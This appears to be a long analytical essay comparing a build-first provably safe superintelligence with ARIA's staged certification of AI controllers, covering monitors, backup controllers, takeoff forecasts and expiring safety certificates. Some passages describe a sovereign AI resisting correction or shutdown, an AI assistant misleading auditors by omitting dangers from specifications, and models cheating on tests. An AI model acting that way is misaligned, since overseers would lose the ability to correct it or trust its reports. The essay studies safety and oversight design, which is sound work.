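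**Specification.** After any such failure, the probability that the frequency drops below 49.5 Hz must be at most one in a million. The controller must also keep every customer connected while the batteries work, since otherwise it could protect the frequency by blacking out a city.

The certificate has to prove that the controller always leaves at least 1 GW of battery power ready, with enough charge to last until other power stations can replace it. The shortfall is 1 GW during the first second and averages 0.5 GW over the next two, so the rotors lose 2 gigawatt-seconds of energy. Each gigawatt-second lost lowers the frequency by 0.125 Hz, so the frequency falls to 49.75 Hz and stops there. It can drop below 49.5 Hz only if the batteries do not respond, which gives the required bound of one in a million. The proof has to hold for every pattern of demand in the model and every decision the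 AI might take.

If electricity prices rise one evening, the AI might propose to sell most of the batteries' charge, leaving only 0.4 GW ready. The verifier cannot confirm that this is safe, so the backup controller takes over before the sale. It follows a simple rule that always holds 1 GW in reserve, even though this costs more.

A failure outside the model leaves much less time. If two power stations fail together and the grid loses 1.5 GW, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.19 Hz per second. No failure in the model could make it fall that fast, so the monitor can detect within moments that something is wrong. After three seconds the batteries supply 1 GW, but the frequency is already down by 0.44 Hz, and the remaining shortfall of 0.5 GW would take it below 49.5 Hz about one second later. To prevent that, the backup has to disconnect 0.5 GW of demand within four seconds of the failure.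 The backup therefore needs its own proof, based on a model that includes double failures, and the monitor has to hand over control before the frequency reaches 49.5 Hz, while the backup still has time to act.

Some errors in the model produce no such warning. As solar panels and wind farms replace older power stations, the energy stored in rotors may fall to 100 gigawatt-seconds. The frequency looks normal until a power station fails, and then it falls twice as fast. The same battery response now lets it drop to 49.5 Hz, with no margin left. The monitor can catch this only if engineers designed it to track which power stations are running. A backup controller therefore protects against the departures from the model that engineers planned to measure, and the audit of the model has to deal with the rest.

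### Three technical areas, and what a demonstration was supposed to change

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three technical areas. Dalrymple matched each to an objection he expected from sceptics.

The first objection was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. *Scaffolding* was meant to address this with a common language for models, specifications and certificates, and with software that experts could use without being mathematicians. By 2025 ARIA was also funding six teams of social scientists, lawyers and philosophers to connect the specifications with society's values.

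*Machine Learning* addressed the objection that a provably safe AI could not compete with ordinary AI. The plan was to train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation. The controller would outperform uncertified ones and have a proven limit on risk. Dalrymple wanted one secure organisation to do this work, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for harmful ones.

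Finally, *Applications* was meant to address the possible objection that industry would use mainstream AI anyway, by putting a certified system into service in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple hoped that one such success would persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was realistic. Governments and companies might then agree to use their most powerful systems only in this way. In his game-theory model, this agreement depended on a short enough wait and large enough profits along the way. Meanwhile, certified systems would make infrastructure more resilient, until humanity could withstand a hostile AI. The acute risk period would then be over, and people could safely use superhuman agents more freely. The goal was the same as in 2022, but Dalrymple now expected to reach it through many certified systems and an agreement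 among their owners.

The step from one success to a scientific consensus was doubtful. Dalrymple looked for first applications in which scientists already understood the system and could predict its behaviour. That is a sensible way to choose a first test, but it limits what the test can prove. Engineers know the physics of a grid well, and its main harms are easy to define, so a certified grid controller would be good evidence that other well-understood machines could be certified. It would be little evidence that the same could be done for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, because the model would have to include people.

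The agreement was less certain still, because rivals could accept the evidence and continue with uncertified systems for the sake of an advantage.

### Why ARIA changed course

In June 2025 ARIA was looking for one team to lead the machine-learning work. Its recruitment notice, *Phase 1* (2025), offered an £18 million grant to a new organisation that would run the work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had also offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

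ARIA cancelled the competition in November, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general models would soon have most of the skills the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they did not stop at once.

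Some evidence for this forecast came from software. ARIA's call for proposals on cybersecurity, published in May 2026, cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. Off-the-shelf language models had to write a program for each specification and a proof that the program met it. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. These results are impressive because such work has usually taken specialists years. But the models were given the specifications, so the benchmark did not test whether they could write good ones. It also did not involve modelling a grid or a hospital.

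The cancelled grant was also meant to show that a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones, which better general models do not show by themselves. Without that result, sceptics can still raise the second objection, that provably safe AI would be too weak or too expensive to compete. The decision also left much of the work to commercial AI companies, whereas Dalrymple had wanted a secure organisation with a board that weighed benefits against risks before releasing anything. He did see an advantage in the change, because ARIA would publish its tools openly and companies could train their models on them. A proof has to cover every case, so it would be harder for a model to cheat on tasks that require one than on ordinary programming tests.

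ARIA then also cancelled its planned call for further applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, although existing projects would run to completion. The applications were originally meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended partly on the hope that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this hypothesis false.

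Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became its director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into *Tooling*, the new name for the first technical area. She also wrote that international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

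The 2026 thesis no longer includes the step that would have restrained everyone else. In the 2024 thesis, certified systems would eventually help persuade rivals to stop using unverified general AI, whereas they now mainly protect the organisations that install them, whatever rivals do. The new aim is easier to achieve because it does not require everyone's consent, but it makes the world safe only if the protected systems can withstand attack by uncertified AI. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what researchers and governments believe is possible, but she no longer relies on this happening in time for an agreement.

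### Cybersecurity first, grids later

ARIA had practical reasons to start with software. Developers can test and replace a program much faster than they could a power station. A program is also easier to model than a society or a human body, since its behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it. And AI is already making cyberattacks cheaper. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of critical infrastructure.

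Even so, the model is far from complete. ARIA's call points out that manufacturers usually describe how a processor executes instructions only in prose, in ambiguous documents hundreds of pages long. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, can introduce new faults. The call also leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or measure physical signals from the hardware. A proof about the program alone does not protect against any of these problems.

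For this reason, ARIA planned to pair its developers with attackers. It set aside £20 million for three to six Blue Teams, which would build and verify security-critical software, and one independent Red Team, which would try to break it. In each eight-week cycle, a Blue Team would have six weeks to build and verify a component while the Red Team was free to watch. The Red Team would then attack the component for a week, and in the last week the Blue Team would study the results and choose a new target. A successful attack would usually expose a gap in the specification or a false assumption about the machine rather than a mistake in the proof.

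Grids are still part of the plan. Ammann lists energy, transport, telecommunications and medical devices among the fields the programme might enter as its tools mature, and she still describes an automated system as combining a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup. She has not committed ARIA to a date, and one of her open questions is whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027.

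She also asks whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters even with a reliable proof checker, because AI assistants will also help write the models and specifications. An assistant could mislead the auditors by leaving out an important danger, and the checker would not detect the omission.

### The programme in late 2026

The first round of the cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA planned for the chosen teams to start on 1 September. In the autumn, ARIA still said on its programme page that it would announce them "in the coming months". On 4 September ARIA reopened the call to further Blue Teams, with quarterly reviews. It set the next deadline for 31 October and planned to tell applicants the result on 30 November. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, lists the award as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

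Work on the tools was further along. Ammann reported in May that ARIA had committed all the money for this work. The theory teams are to produce what ARIA calls a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for models and specifications. Other teams are building the software that will store the models and check the proofs. ARIA has moved the programme from its research area on mathematics for safe AI to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

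The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so the first cybersecurity teams have about fifteen months to produce verified components and have attackers test them. ARIA has not scheduled a comparable test of a certified AI controller on a working grid.

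## How fast can AI advance before each strategy fails?

Proofs, and the models and specifications behind them, take time to find and check. The time available depends on the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People often describe a takeoff as simply fast or slow, which conflates three separate assumptions about how long it lasts, how far one project pulls ahead, and how much warning everyone else gets.

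### Speed, lead and warning

A fast takeoff can turn a short head start into a large gap. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million. But even in a fast takeoff, rivals who buy the same chips and copy each other's methods may all advance together, leaving no project far ahead. A slow takeoff can also produce a dominant project, for example if one government controls most of the world's advanced chips.

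The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how much warning people get, either. A three-year takeoff could surprise everyone if companies kept their best systems secret, while people with good measurements might see a six-month takeoff coming years in advance.

The build-first plan needs a decisive lead, because its one system has to be able to stop everyone else's. It needs no public warning, because it doesn't require the public to do anything. The team also needs a long period beforehand to finish its proofs while nobody else is close. The plan would work best with decades of slow progress, followed by a very fast takeoff that the team starts.

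Certifying AI domain by domain requires a period of years in which AI is useful enough to cover the cost of certification but uncertified systems cannot yet overwhelm certified ones. It also requires that no project outside the scheme be far ahead. Advance warning matters much more for this strategy than for building one proven-safe AI first, because regulators and rival companies have to agree on the evidence before they act on it.

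### The case for a fast, local takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post that disputes this conclusion, describes the steps. People build an AI slightly better than themselves at designing AI. That AI designs a better one, which then designs an even better one.

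Yudkowsky defended a version of this argument in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet only humans developed science and industry. A modest change in design might therefore bring an enormous gain in ability. The brains that evolution produced also never improved the process of evolution itself, whereas an AI could use each gain in intelligence to find the next. If the crucial insights fitted into one program, a small team could find them first and be far ahead before outsiders noticed.

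In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a system would get by reinvesting its intelligence in its own design. He had earlier compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows exponentially if each causes even slightly more than one. He argued from the evolution of the human brain that the returns to intelligence had not fallen off sharply, but he had no measurement of the returns for machines.

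Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the speed of takeoff affects whether one project can gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Rivals in past technological races had usually caught up within months or a few years, so if a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

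### The case for a gradual, widely shared takeoff

Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many skills and pieces of knowledge, which different people improve separately. A firm that improved a few of them would sell its products and buy the rest, as firms do now, and would not outgrow the world economy alone. Even so, he thought growth might become very fast. The world economy doubled about once in a thousand years under farming and about once in 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size would bring doubling times of weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

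In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be faster than any growth in history. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because somebody would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built a transformative one, and with so many people looking for profitable uses, the earlier system would already have changed the economy. He thought the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans was a poor guide to AI progress, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early.

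The crux is whether an undiscovered design idea would make an enormous difference to AI. So far, AI has developed more as Hanson and Christiano expected. Several companies sell similar systems, which have improved through spending on chips and data and through many smaller advances. This makes it much less likely that a small, unknown team will overtake everyone. But it is weaker evidence about what will happen when AI does most of the research, because humans have directed nearly all the progress so far.

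### The staged plan's clock

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that his plan could work only if scientists agreed that certified AI could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years. He assumed that people then thought the necessary research would take 30 years. A successful programme might lower their estimate to 13 years, and he estimated that the research would actually take 10 years after such a success. Fifteen years from February 2024, when he published the first version, is early 2039. Ten years from the programme's planned end is the end of 2037.

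Dalrymple's ten years relied on an agreement among the main AI developers, not on a prediction that AI would take that long to become dangerous if left alone. Ammann no longer expects such an agreement in time. Without one, the time available for the staged plan depends on how soon developers of uncertified AI build a dangerous system.

### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit, publishes the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks.

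The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, such an error would shift a forecast by about five months, which matters little to a plan that takes ten years.

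A more serious difficulty is that equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide a change in how fast AI is improving.

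Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can mark. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and covered longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

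OpenAI's records of its own research show similarly uneven performance. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

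Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest. Naam is right that results on tidy tasks overstate AI's ability. But the success rate on the longer tasks still nearly tripled in seven months, so OpenAI's figures do not show that progress is slow.

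The most direct evidence about AI doing AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

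The overall result is also uncertain, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

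Outsiders cannot check the analysis properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

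### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A faster pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their model has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. In simplified notation, the acceleration sustains itself if

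r × e × c > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so *r* is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The response of that score to better algorithms, *c*, is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point is *e*. For the product of all three to exceed 1, *e* must exceed 1/6.5, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

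The available evidence suggests a lower figure. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a gain of 16 ECI points since February 2025. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent.

With *e* at 0.09, the product is about 0.6. In this simple model, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double the pace of progress. METR's result at Anthropic is compatible with this estimate.

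The estimate does not leave a safe margin, though. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gain, which would make the feedback weaker. But they also think each extra point now helps research more than earlier points did, which an average over 16 points would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

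A shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an intelligence explosion, however clever the AI researchers are, and so could running out of easy improvements. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. METR's reviewers saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

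### Forecasts

If the most alarmed forecasters are right, the staged plan has almost no time. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. After METR's report, he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. This was a possibility he feared, not a median forecast. Even the end of that period falls before ARIA's programme is due to finish. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

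Forecasters expected less acceleration a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues report the results of a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Those probabilities look low now that the pace at Anthropic has nearly doubled within about a year, although METR measured something different there and at only one company.

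In 2023 the economist Tom Davidson modelled how long the takeoff would last, from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to the point when it could automate all of them. A summary under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives his median as 2.9 years. His 80 per cent interval was 0.8 to 12.5 years. The ten years Dalrymple wanted for the staged plan are near the slow end of that range.

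### How much warning has there been?

Outsiders saw the acceleration at Anthropic late. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when unreleased models are included. From the released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Even specialists underestimated the acceleration, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

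Anthropic may also have missed its models crossing its own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, which is long enough for AI time horizons to nearly double at the rate METR estimated in January.

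Better measurement may not fully solve the problem. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Regulators may therefore act too late if they wait for a clear acceleration, but they will raise false alarms if they treat every burst of progress as an explosion. This is a serious weakness for the staged plan, because rivals are unlikely to accept burdensome limits based on evidence they cannot see.

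Secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large gains from using AI in their research, which is some evidence that neither is far ahead of the other. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power.

### Faster AI also makes proofs cheaper

AI progress shortens the time available, but it also speeds up part of the work. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple hoped that AI would make formal verification of critical software "faster and cheaper". This is plausible because developers can train AI on enormous numbers of automatically checked proofs. Cunningham and colleagues expect an early acceleration to be concentrated in easily checked tasks, including software and mathematics.

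Auditing a world model and deciding how much risk is acceptable require judgement, and METR's tests suggest that AI is weaker at judgement. As proofs take less work to produce, modelling and auditing will take up more of the remaining time.

Suppose that certifying AI for one domain takes six years: three for the proofs, and three for building the model, agreeing on the specification and testing the equipment. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the whole job takes 3.3 years. Now suppose that the same progress brings dangerous AI in two years instead of ten. The work is 2.7 years shorter, but the deadline is eight years earlier, so certification finishes too late. Even if the proofs took no time, the other work would still take three years. AI could speed up that work too, but people would then be relying on its judgement where no proof protects them.

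Proof is a larger part of the job in software, so fast AI progress strengthens the case for ARIA's move to cybersecurity.

Faster AI progress helps the build-first plan less than it helps domain-by-domain certification. Many of MIRI's open problems were about finding the right definition, such as what it means for an agent to trust its successor, and AI can search for a proof only after somebody has stated the theorem. If AI also became good at finding definitions, a small team might complete decades of theory in a short time. But its rivals could use similar AI to make their own systems more capable without waiting for a proof. Faster progress would help the team win only if its AI were much better than its rivals' AI, or if the rivals agreed to wait.

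The estimates below assume that a takeoff begins with the proofs and tools available in late 2026, and that developers have not agreed to slow down.

| Length of takeoff | Build-first plan | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: about ten years | The team has time to work on its theory, but rivals probably keep pace, so a proven-safe system would not gain a decisive lead. | Organisations could certify AI in several domains. Ending the acute risk period would still require restraint by rivals or very strong defences. |
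| Medium: about three years | One project might gain a decisive lead, but the team is unlikely to finish its proofs first. | Developers could verify important software and perhaps one controller for a well-understood system such as a grid. |
| Fast: about three months | The leading project could gain a decisive advantage, almost certainly without a proof. | Only components already verified and installed would help. There would be no time to audit a new domain or negotiate a treaty. |

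## Is safety proved once before launch or renewed for each deployment?

A short takeoff harms a safety plan less if some of its proofs can wait. In the build-first plan none can, because the team launches once and everything it relies on has to be true by then. In the staged plan, a certificate covers one system for a limited period, so organisations can leave the proofs for later periods and domains until they reach them, and use what they have learned in the meantime.

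The table lists what each strategy must establish. Some of these claims are theorems about a program or a mathematical model. Others, such as the claim that a goal is good or that a model is accurate, depend on evidence and judgement.

| Strategy | Claim | Period it covers | When it must be established | Who checks it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-first | Humanity would want a superintelligence to pursue this goal. | All time after launch | Before launch | The team, and a Last Judge if it appoints one | The system creates a future that people did not want, and nobody can reverse it. |
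| Build-first | The finished system really has this goal. | The moment of launch | Before launch | The team | The system pursues something else with the same power. |
| Build-first | The goal survives every change the system makes to itself. | All time after launch | Before launch | The team | The goal changes, and the altered system protects the new one. |
| Build-first | The system approves its successors by sound reasoning. | Every later version | Before launch | The team | One flaw can spoil all later versions. |
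| Staged | The world model covers every effect that matters to the specification. | One certification period | Before deployment and at each renewal | Experts in the domain and outside auditors | The system can cause harm although its certificate is valid. |
| Staged | The specification rules out the harms that people want to avoid. | One certification period | Before deployment and at each renewal | Regulators and the public | The system causes harm that the specification permits. |
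| Staged | The AI controller meets the specification in the model. | One certification period | Before deployment or, with runtime checks, before each action | A proof checker | The controller can break the specification even if the model is right. |
| Staged | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. | As long as anyone uses the checker | Before the first certificate | Specialists in formal verification | Every certificate that relied on the checker becomes doubtful. |
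| Staged | The monitor detects departures from the model while the backup can still act. | One certification period | Before deployment and at each renewal | Engineers, by proof and by testing | Harm arrives without warning. |
| Staged | The system can stop safely when its period ends. | The shutdown and its after-effects | Before deployment | Engineers and regulators | Operators have to choose between an uncertified system and a dangerous shutdown. |
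| Staged | The risks of all certified systems add up to an acceptable total. | The whole programme | Before each further deployment | A national or international regulator | Society runs more risk than it agreed to. |

Even the staged plan needs one lasting proof that its checker is correct, because a flaw in the checker would undermine every certificate that depended on it. A proof's assumptions about the world can become outdated even though its logic remains valid, so renewing a certificate mostly means checking those assumptions again.

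### Why a sovereign needs its proof before launch

A sovereign with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since being rewritten or switched off would stop it from pursuing that goal. MIRI's researchers looked for a way to remove this reason and found none that met all their requirements. If the sovereign is also a singleton, nobody has the power to overrule it, so an inspector could refuse to renew its certificate but could not enforce the refusal.

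The guarantee also has to cover an unlimited future. An annual risk of one in a million might satisfy a regulator of power stations, but if the risk stayed at that level, the chance of at least one failure over three million years would be about 95 per cent. The annual risk has to shrink fast enough that the total over all future years stays small. The team would have to prove before launch that this will hold for versions of the system that nobody has built yet.

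A bounded system is easier to stop partly because its task can be finished. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimisation brings no benefit. For example, a grid controller that keeps the frequency within limits has met its specification. A sovereign designed to make the future as good as possible could always do more with extra time and resources, so stopping would always reduce what it achieves.

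MIRI's later target, a limited AI that performs one decisive task, would not need a guarantee that it will stay safe indefinitely. Its makers would still need to prove it safe before launch, because a mistake in that task could be catastrophic, and people might not survive to learn from it.

### Certificates that expire

The certificates that Dalrymple describes in his ARIA thesis typically guarantee that if condition A holds at a starting time, the probability of outcome B at a later time lies within stated limits. For the grid in the earlier example, A would include the energy stored in the rotors and the health of the batteries, and B would be that the frequency had stayed above 49.5 Hz. The guarantee ends at the later time, and someone then has to establish A again.

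Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should shut down or move to a safe mode if nobody has successfully verified it for redeployment by the end of its deployment period. The operator would then have to act to keep the system running, whereas a regulator who doubts an ordinary product has to intervene to stop it. A limited period also makes the proof easier because the proof has to cover less time. They also suggest AI hardware with a provable time limit, which would enforce the deadline even if the operator ignored it.

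A certificate needs an end date even if nobody modifies the system, because the system's surroundings change, sometimes in response to the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, so a safety record from the early years would no longer apply.

How often to renew a safety proof depends on how quickly its model of the world becomes inaccurate. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the model stops matching the world in a way the monitor misses, and that every renewal finds and corrects the error. With annual renewal, a system would on average operate under an inaccurate model about 1 per cent of the time. Monthly renewal would reduce that to below 0.1 per cent, while renewal every ten years would raise it to about 9 per cent. But monthly renewal of 1,000 systems would take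 12,000 audits a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable methods exist, developers could use them to verify each new system at a lower marginal cost. The ARIA thesis also calls for version control for models, specifications and proofs, which could help auditors find the proofs that depend on an altered assumption. Both ideas reduce the work of producing and checking proofs more than the work of judging whether a model still fits the world.

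A system must be safe to stop when its guarantee expires. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should simply disable the controller of a moving car. A controller might also meet its guarantee for a year by postponing maintenance and wearing out the batteries, but leave the grid about to fail. B must therefore require the system to end the period in a state from which the backup, or the next controller, can safely take over.

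Some effects outlast the system that caused them. If a DNA screener wrongly approves an order, switching the screener off a month later does not retrieve the pathogen. The guarantee has to cover the time the consequences take to appear, which may be far longer than the system runs.

Operators will also press for extensions when their audits are late, for example if a grid depends on its AI controller and the backup costs much more to run. The rule will hold only if people can live with the backup for as long as the audit takes.

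### A risk budget for a thousand deployments

Suppose regulators want the chance of any catastrophe to stay below 1 per cent across 1,000 deployments that each run for ten years. That makes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 deployment-years. If every deployment gets the same share, each may carry a risk of at most

0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001

per year, or one in a million.

As with the rewrites of a self-improving AI, regulators can add up the separate risks even if failures are related. The sum double-counts cases where two systems fail together, so it may overstate the chance of at least one failure but never understates it. The budget doesn't measure how large a failure would be, however. If all 1,000 systems contain the same fault, a catastrophe may be less likely than if their faults were unrelated, but it may happen in a thousand places at once.

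Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/*n*, whose combined rate is then at most 1/*n*². Two independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand years of use would therefore meet the one-in-a-million target. But if both rely on the same sensor or AI model, they may fail together once in a thousand years, or an expected ten times over 10,000 deployment-years.

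The budget also assumes that every world model holds, because each certificate limits the risk only within its model. Let *p* be the proven annual limit, *q* the chance that a model is false in a given year, and *h* the chance that a false model leads to catastrophe. The total risk is then at most

10,000 × (*p* + *q* × *h*).

Suppose that *p* is one in a million, that one model in a thousand is false, and that monitors and backups prevent catastrophe in 99 out of 100 such cases. Then *q* × *h* is one in 100,000, and the limit on total risk rises from 1 to 11 per cent. Ten of those eleven percentage points come from errors that the proofs don't address, and no theorem supplies *q* or *h*. To get back to 1 per cent, regulators might divide the allowed risk equally between *p* and *q* × *h*. The proven limit would then have to be one in two million, and at most one model in 20,000 could be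 false in a given year.

Experience cannot confirm such small risks either. If all 10,000 deployment-years passed without a catastrophe, and the deployments were independent, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the annual risk was below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the target. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the programme had kept within its risk budget, although records of smaller faults could show where the models were wrong.

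### How regulators treat products that change

Regulators already deal with products that change after approval, although they rely mainly on testing and engineering judgement. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers often want to retrain AI on new data, so they would have to apply repeatedly.

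A law passed in 2022 gave manufacturers another route, the *predetermined change control plan*, which they submit together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol sets in advance the criteria that each change must meet. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

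The trade publication Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detected as many real cases. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the software predict instability before it began.

FDA's guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". But in November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. The AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms did not change in use, though FDA had approved plans under which manufacturers could improve a model.

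FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before those changes. This guards against gradual drift, because manufacturers can't use one product's unreviewed changes as the starting point for the next.

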